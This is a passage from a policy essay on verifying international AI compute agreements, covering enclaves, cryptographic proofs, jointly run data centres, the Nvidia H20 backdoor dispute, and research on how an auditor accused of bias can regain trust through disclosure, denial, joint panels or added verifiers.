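The pilot used a single GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on AI verification, reports that the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes and that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for them. It adds that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research before governments can rely on them. These enclaves are close to being useful for audits of cooperative companies, but not for a treaty between rivals.

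### A mutually verified data centre

Neither a proof nor an enclave test would tell Washington what else a Chinese data centre had been doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose to check samples of all its declared work. The two countries would build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre together, and neither would have access to the data inside. Verification would work like this:

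1. While the inspected country's chips work, hardware produces commitments to the code, data and results. This hardware could be the enclave features already in some AI chips, or new devices attached to the network.
2. The other country receives only the commitments. The inspected country keeps the full records.
3. The other country later picks some commitments at random, and the inspected country sends the matching records to the neutral data centre.
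4. The neutral data centre confirms that the records match the commitments, repeats the work and tests whether it followed the rules.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Random sampling makes this practical because the number of samples needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the size of the data centre. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A secret training run that accounted for 10% of a site's work would have a 95% chance of appearing in 29 samples. If it accounted for 1%, the same chance would require about 300 samples.

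Repeating the work is useful only if an honest repeat gives the same answer. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that results match exactly if the verifier knows the type of chip, the software, the number format and how many requests the chip processed together. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Many engineers have assumed that AI chips are too unpredictable for exact matches, which would force verifiers to accept approximate ones and give cheats an excuse for small discrepancies. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so a verifier might not need identical hardware.

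These experiments tested models answering prompts, but to check an agreement on training runs, a verifier would have to repeat parts of the training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) did this for models of up to 2 billion parameters. Its system records every update to the model and replays a random selection, which lengthened training by at most 19%. Liu and Sharma designed the system to check claims in research papers, and it relies on disguised software that they assume the trainer cannot alter. A government would probably not accept that assumption about a rival state.

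The recording equipment is at an earlier stage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have designed a device that would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a data centre, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. In a related working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sets a target for the complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

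Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

Governments could start verifying sooner if human inspectors did some of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, concludes that physical access, such as data-centre inspections, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. MIRI believes that advanced AI will most likely kill everyone if development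 continues under current conditions, so it has a strong interest in showing that governments could verify a halt. Its survey nevertheless lists problems that remain unsolved, including the security of current chips against states. Governments would also have to trust the inspectors, which technical proof was meant to make unnecessary.

### The chip's maker and the H20 dispute

An enclave's guarantees depend on the company that made the chip. If the secrets inside the chip leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for its products, the signed fingerprint is worthless. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes enclaves as moving trust to the chip vendor. For a Chinese developer using American chips, the vendor would be Nvidia.

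Chinese regulators questioned that trust in the summer of 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American export controls. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow it again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden ways to access or control a chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

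The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of the Act becoming law, mainly to stop smuggling. MIRI explains that a chip can exchange signals with several servers, and the delays show roughly where it is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server.

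On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building in such features would help hackers. He was arguing against both the American proposals and the Chinese accusation.

The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and a bill that had not passed wasn't evidence about chips already on sale. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation may have been partly tactical. But Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, and its denial was hard to prove. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip, because the techniques that might work would destroy it.

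In August 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. That December, the company announced optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. Nvidia said the software could not control the chips remotely and that it would publish the code customers install. The same month, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but by November 2026 his administration was tightening chip controls again.

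Published code lets a customer see what that software does, but it doesn't show what else the chip can do. A location check that reassures the US government may therefore give the Chinese government more reason to distrust the chip. If the two governments ever wanted to use American chips to verify an agreement, they would have to deal with this suspicion first.

Some designs rely less on the chip's maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours cryptographic proofs because anyone can check them without trusting particular hardware. Users still have to trust the software that checks the proof, although they can inspect it. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. In Cankaya's design, each country relies only on devices it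 made itself. Simple optical splitters would let the host see everything the other country's devices send out. Guards and cameras would still have to protect the equipment from tampering.

### What the records leave out

A proof about declared work gives no evidence about work done elsewhere. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues state that undeclared computers are outside the scope of their device, even if it records a known site completely.

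This can make a perfect proof less useful than an ordinary auditor. Suppose A again sees a 20% chance that B is cheating. B provides flawless proofs for its declared data centres, but A thinks there is a 50% chance that any cheating would involve an undeclared one. The proofs would lower A's estimate to only 11%, still above A's 10% limit. An honest auditor who made mistakes but could search everywhere would lower it to 2.7%.

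Closing this gap requires other kinds of evidence. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because only a few companies can make the chips. Harack and colleagues expect governments to use satellites and intelligence to look for undeclared sites. Both methods involve people and institutions whose reports the other side might doubt.

### Who writes the test and sets the threshold

In the Gemini pilot, the enclave hid AVERI's questions from Google, but AVERI's staff judged the model's answers. Google therefore had to trust AVERI's choice of questions and its marking. A developer that thought a private test was unfair would have trouble making its case without seeing the questions, but showing them would spoil the test for later use.

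Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test measures what its authors say it does. These would make a dishonest test harder to pass off, though Harack and colleagues accept that they may never be perfect. The parties would also have to trust whoever writes the meta-evaluation.

People also decide how much cheating a proof should rule out. Song's system checks a random sample of a model's calculations while the developer runs the model normally. Under the default settings, it offers a guarantee only against responses in which at least half of the calculation, or half of the generated text, breaks the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Mathematics can be used to work out how much work each threshold requires, but two governments would still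 have to judge which one is adequate, just as seismology could not settle the number of nuclear inspections.

### Who judges a mismatch

Some checks will eventually fail, and Cankaya points out that a verifier cannot tell from a technical mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. Proofs have a similar problem. Song notes that an honest company may sometimes be unable to produce one when its normal system rounds numbers differently from the stand-in used for the proof.

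Even rare errors would add up. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it made a million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, an honest country would face about one suspicious result every day. The agreement would soon collapse if the other country treated each one as a violation, but if it dismissed them all as malfunctions, a country that was cheating could use the same excuse.

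Cankaya proposes measuring in advance how often honest systems fail, and agreeing on steps in which the inspected country discloses more and more until the cause of a failure is clear. Automated checks could resolve most cases, leaving people to judge only a few. But Cankaya does not say in the draft who those people would be, and asks readers for a procedure that would satisfy both sides. The verdict on whether a country has cheated would depend on those few cases, and a government that expected to lose could accuse the judges of bias.

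## What restores confidence in a verifier after a charge of bias?

In the running example, A stopped relying on clean reports once it estimated a greater than 0.35 chance that the auditor was captured. If an accusation has raised that estimate to 0.5, a remedy has to lower it or give A evidence that requires less trust in the auditor.

### Disclosing the conflict

The easiest remedy is to disclose the tie, so that readers can give the report less weight. This works only if readers know how much to discount the report and the person disclosing the tie doesn't change their advice because of the disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both conditions on 147 students. Some, as advisers, examined jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. The others, as estimators, read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away,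 and guessed its value.

Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimators' guesses were accurate, but others earned more when the guesses were too high. Only some estimators learned of this conflict of interest.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a follow-up in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand so that nobody would overlook it.

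| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion, coins (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's error, coins | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's suggestion, houses (true average about $190,000) | about $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

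Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough. In the house experiment, disclosure added about $19,000 to the average suggestion, while estimators increased their discount by only about $14,000. They earned over a third less as a result. In the coin experiment, the fall in earnings was just short of statistical significance. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

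Later results are mixed. A direct replication of the house experiment again found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict. The replication alone found little effect on estimators, but across the two experiments combined, estimators earned less with disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) again used jars of coins but gave advisers a reputation to protect, and found that reputation restrained them but disclosure did not.

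Disclosure has worked better in some experiments that included feedback, sanctions or a concern for reputation. Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Bias would be much harder to recognise in an auditor who sincerely believes a paying client is safe.

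Auditors differ from these advisers because they can show evidence and usually don't earn more by exaggerating more. But disclosure has a further limitation after an accusation, which is that the accuser may already know what is disclosed. A already knew that B provided most of the auditor's income, so A would learn nothing from being told. A complete list of the auditor's ties could at most reassure A that there were no others.

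### Changing the terms instead

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, measured which conflicts of interest reduce trust the most. They showed economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research findings, asked them how much they believed each one, and then revealed something about its authors. On average, a conflict of interest reduced trust by 28%.

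The size of a payment made little difference. Trust fell by 37% if the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% if the fee was $1 million. An auditor accused of bias would therefore probably win back little trust by cutting its fee. To win back more, it would probably have to stop taking the client's money altogether, for example by being paid from a pooled fund.

Control over the results mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the findings, but rose by 12% if it had supplied the data and waived that right. The survey was about economics papers, and a right to redact trade secrets is narrower than a right to review everything. Still, the survey suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic could do more for an evaluator's credibility by giving up control over the evaluator's reports than by having it disclose more of its ties.

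### Apologising or denying

An accused verifier also has to decide how to answer. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found that the best answer depends on whether the accusation concerns competence or integrity. In the study, 200 students imagined they were hiring a tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. The recruiter tells the candidate that, according to her references, she once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions she allegedly didn't know the tax rules, and in others she allegedly did it on purpose. She then either apologises and promises it won't happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

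In a second experiment, another 444 students also read an official ruling that the candidate was innocent or guilty. The table shows how willing students were to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two rows come from a separate group of 71 students.

| Stage | Accused of incompetence | Accused of dishonesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the accusation | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Just after the accusation | 3.3 | 2.0 |
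| After an apology | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| After a denial | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| After a denial and a ruling of innocence | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| After an apology and a ruling of guilt | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| After a denial and a ruling of guilt | 2.9 | 2.8 |

An apology worked slightly better than a denial when the charge was incompetence, but a denial worked clearly better when the charge was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that people excuse a single mistake, because capable people sometimes perform badly, but treat a single dishonest act as proof of bad character. An auditor who carelessly missed a violation would therefore do well to admit it, while one accused of favouring B would be tempted to deny it.

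A should give such a denial almost no weight, because a captured auditor would issue one too. The students were too generous to the candidate who denied the charge. When the official ruling found her guilty of dishonesty, those who had heard her lie about it rated her integrity about the same as those who had heard her confess (2.7 and 2.6), though they were less willing to hire her.

Later experiments on trust between individuals have mostly found the same pattern, but the evidence on organisations conflicts. Denial has sometimes worked better for companies even when there was strong evidence of guilt. Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily* that the promise of reform in a company's apology counts for more than its admission of guilt. Organisations may have an advantage over individuals because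 they can dismiss staff and change their rules, and outsiders can check whether they have. An auditor with an undisclosed tie to B could admit the tie, remove the people involved and still defend its finding.

### Asking someone else to investigate

In the second experiment, candidates who denied the charge and were then found innocent received ratings at least as high as those the separate group gave before any accusation. Neither an apology nor a denial alone had achieved this. The comparison is rough because the ratings came from different students, but it suggests that an outside investigation can do much more to restore confidence in an innocent verifier than the verifier can do itself.

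Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent "auditor of auditors" that could carry out such investigations of AI auditors. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that would stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor.

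The students had no reason to distrust the official ruling, but relying parties may well distrust the investigator. A would then go from doubting the auditor to doubting whoever cleared it. An American body that audits the auditors might satisfy two American developers, but the Chinese government could suspect that body as easily as it suspected the auditors.

### Panels that both sides appoint

The parties can appoint a panel together rather than rely on a single investigator. In the usual arrangement, which comes from arbitration, each side names one member and both sides agree on a third as chair. If they can't agree, an outside authority chooses the chair.

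A panel is most convincing when it is unanimous. If A's appointee has seen all the evidence and signs a clean report on B, A can treat that report almost like one from an auditor it trusts completely. B would find it hard to dismiss an adverse finding signed by its own appointee.

When the panel splits, the chair decides, so the parties again rely on one person. Members tend to split according to who appointed them. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 investment disputes and found that the losing side's appointee had written nearly all of the 34 dissents. This could mean that appointees favour the side that chose them, or that each side chooses someone who already shares its views. Either way, a dissent from A's appointee would do little to persuade B.

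The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal shows that a joint panel can survive serious accusations between hostile states. The two governments created it in 1981, after the hostage crisis, to settle financial claims. Each appoints three of its nine judges, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside authority makes the appointments. In 1982 Iran tried to remove one of the neutral judges, Nils Mangård of Sweden, for bias, but the outside authority refused. In 1984, two Iranian judges physically attacked him.

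The tribunal stopped work for some months. Iran then replaced the two judges, and the tribunal went on to resolve almost 4,000 claims. It helped that Iranian money was already in an account reserved for paying successful American claimants, so Iran could not avoid paying by walking out. A and B have no such account unless each deposits money it would lose by leaving. The tribunal also ruled on documents and legal arguments, whereas an AI verifier would need continuing access to data centres.

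### The Argentine-Brazilian agency

Argentina and Brazil have used joint appointment for nuclear inspections. Both had developed ways to enrich uranium outside international safeguards, and neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when they agreed in 1991 to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They set up a common inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission.

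The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials sends inspectors from each country to check the other's sites. Most of them work for nuclear organisations in their own country and serve the agency only when called on. They report to the agency, so both governments receive the same findings, which would not be guaranteed if each government inspected the other directly. Because Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites, Brazil would have difficulty claiming that the agency had been too lenient with Argentina.

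Brazil might still worry that Argentine inspectors would accuse it unfairly, but Argentina would then have to expect the same from Brazilian inspectors. Outsiders worry that the two countries might agree to overlook each other's violations. So the IAEA also inspects both countries, under an agreement with them and ABACC, and draws its own conclusions.

The second inspectorate has not ended every dispute. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges at the Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, saying it had to protect industrial secrets. The two sides negotiated for months before agreeing on what the inspectors could see.

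ABACC has operated for more than thirty years without a serious breach between its members, Argentina and Brazil. But relations had improved before the two countries created it. Civilian presidents had replaced military rulers in both, and in the late 1980s the presidents visited each other's once-secret nuclear sites. Parties that already expect each other to comply can tolerate a lot of doubt about a verifier, as the earlier table of A's initial estimates showed. ABACC's success is therefore better evidence that joint inspection can preserve trust than that it can create trust between rivals such as the United States and China.

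### Testing the methods before the treaty

It is easier to reject a method after it has produced an unwelcome result. Experts from all sides can prevent this by testing the method first, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test ban. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the group in 1976, and seismologists from both Cold War blocs took part. They designed a system for exchanging earthquake records between countries and ran large trials of it in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995.

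Governments had told the group not to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban. This let the scientists work on station quality, data formats and detection limits while their governments still disagreed about the treaty. Negotiators had a tested design to build on when talks began in 1994, and they finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty two years later.

The treaty also leaves the verifier fewer judgments that could be biased. Its organisation collects and analyses data from a worldwide network of stations and sends the data to all member states, but each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the organisation's analysis can have its own scientists examine the same data.

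An earlier attempt had gone wrong because it was too quick. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva for less than two months and agreed on a control system of about 170 land stations and ten ships. A few months later, new data from American underground tests suggested that explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. The United States wanted to revise the conclusions, but Soviet negotiators objected to reopening a settled question, and the honest correction looked to them much like a tactical move.

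Years of joint testing did not end the political dispute either. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued, among other things, that nobody could verify it, and the treaty has still not entered into force. But the monitoring network detected North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 onwards.

Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing that experts revise as the technology changes. These could start as separate national or unofficial exercises. For sensitive work, a panel that both sides trust could keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. The experts would need to repeat the tests whenever the chips or training methods changed, and the governments would have to agree beforehand on when to do so.

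### Adding a second verifier

A and B could also keep the suspect auditor and hire a second. Suppose A thinks each auditor has an independent 50% chance of being captured. A cheating B would get a clean report from a given auditor with probability 0.55, and from both with probability 0.55², or about 0.30. A complying B would get two clean reports with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. Two clean reports would therefore reduce A's initial 20% suspicion to 7.7%, below its 10% limit.

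If one tie, such as a common funder, would capture both auditors or neither, a cheating B would get two clean reports whenever the tie had captured them. The probability that a cheating B gets two clean reports therefore rises to about 0.51, and A's suspicion falls only to 12.2%, the same as if A had sent the first auditor back.

| Verifiers, all reporting "clean" | Chance that B is cheating if doubts are independent | The same if one tie would capture all of them | Chance that sound verifiers deny an honest B a full set of clean reports |
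| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 12.6% | 12.6% | 10% |
| Two | 7.7% | 12.2% | 19% |
| Three | 4.6% | 12.6% | 27% |

A may not know whether the auditors share a tie. In this example, two clean reports are enough only if A puts the chance that they do below about 49%. It matters much less if sound auditors tend to make the same honest mistakes. Even if they always made the same ones, two clean reports would leave an 8.1% chance of cheating, as long as A's doubts about whether each auditor is captured were independent.

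Adding verifiers with the same funders and social circle, like those Bak-Coleman mapped, does little to restore confidence, even if each is good. A developer would do better to choose a second evaluator with different funders and no recent staff in common with the first, such as a university team or a foreign government institute.

The last column shows the disadvantage for B. An honest company fails to get two clean reports from sound auditors 19% of the time, compared with 10% for one report. Nearly all of these failures are split results, in which one auditor clears B and the other does not. In the example, a split should raise A's estimate that B is cheating to 57%, because a captured auditor would never have reported a violation. The parties therefore need to agree in advance how to resolve a split, perhaps by sending the disputed evidence to a joint panel. Otherwise, honest companies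 will often face accusations.

### When to reform a verifier and when to replace it

Reform makes sense when the accusation concerns a tie that the verifier can cut and nobody has shown that the tie changed its findings. The verifier keeps its experience, and outsiders can check the change. If pooled pay and random assignment reduced A's estimate of the probability that the verifier is captured from 0.5 to 0.3, A would put the chance that B was cheating at 9% after a clean report, and could cooperate again.

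A new verifier may seem less biased but catch fewer violations. Suppose A thinks there is only a 20% chance that the new verifier is captured, but it catches 60% of violations instead of the old verifier's 90%. A clean report from the new verifier would leave a 12.4% chance that B is cheating, hardly better than the 12.6% from the old one. If both verifiers worked side by side and cleared B, the chance would fall to 7.6%. Keeping the old verifier until the new one has gained experience is therefore worthwhile, if the inspected party will still admit it.

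A verifier has to be replaced if good evidence shows that it changed findings to suit one party or passed secrets to an enemy. A promise of reform would do little to restore confidence then, because a captured verifier would make the same promise. The successor also has to differ from the old verifier in whatever caused the damage, as UNMOVIC did, because a new name for the same people and funding would not change A's estimate.

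The parties may also have to remove an innocent verifier if a party whose cooperation is essential will never believe it. This is unfair to the verifier and sets a dangerous precedent, since a party could then use complaints to get rid of any verifier that came close to finding a violation. The parties can limit the danger by letting a joint panel decide on removal and by keeping existing findings in force until someone has rechecked them.

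Before replacing a verifier accused of bias, the other parties should ask the accuser to name a successor and to say what evidence from that successor would convince it. The accuser should commit to both answers before the successor reports anything. If the accuser can't name any verifier it would believe, replacing this one will not restore its confidence.
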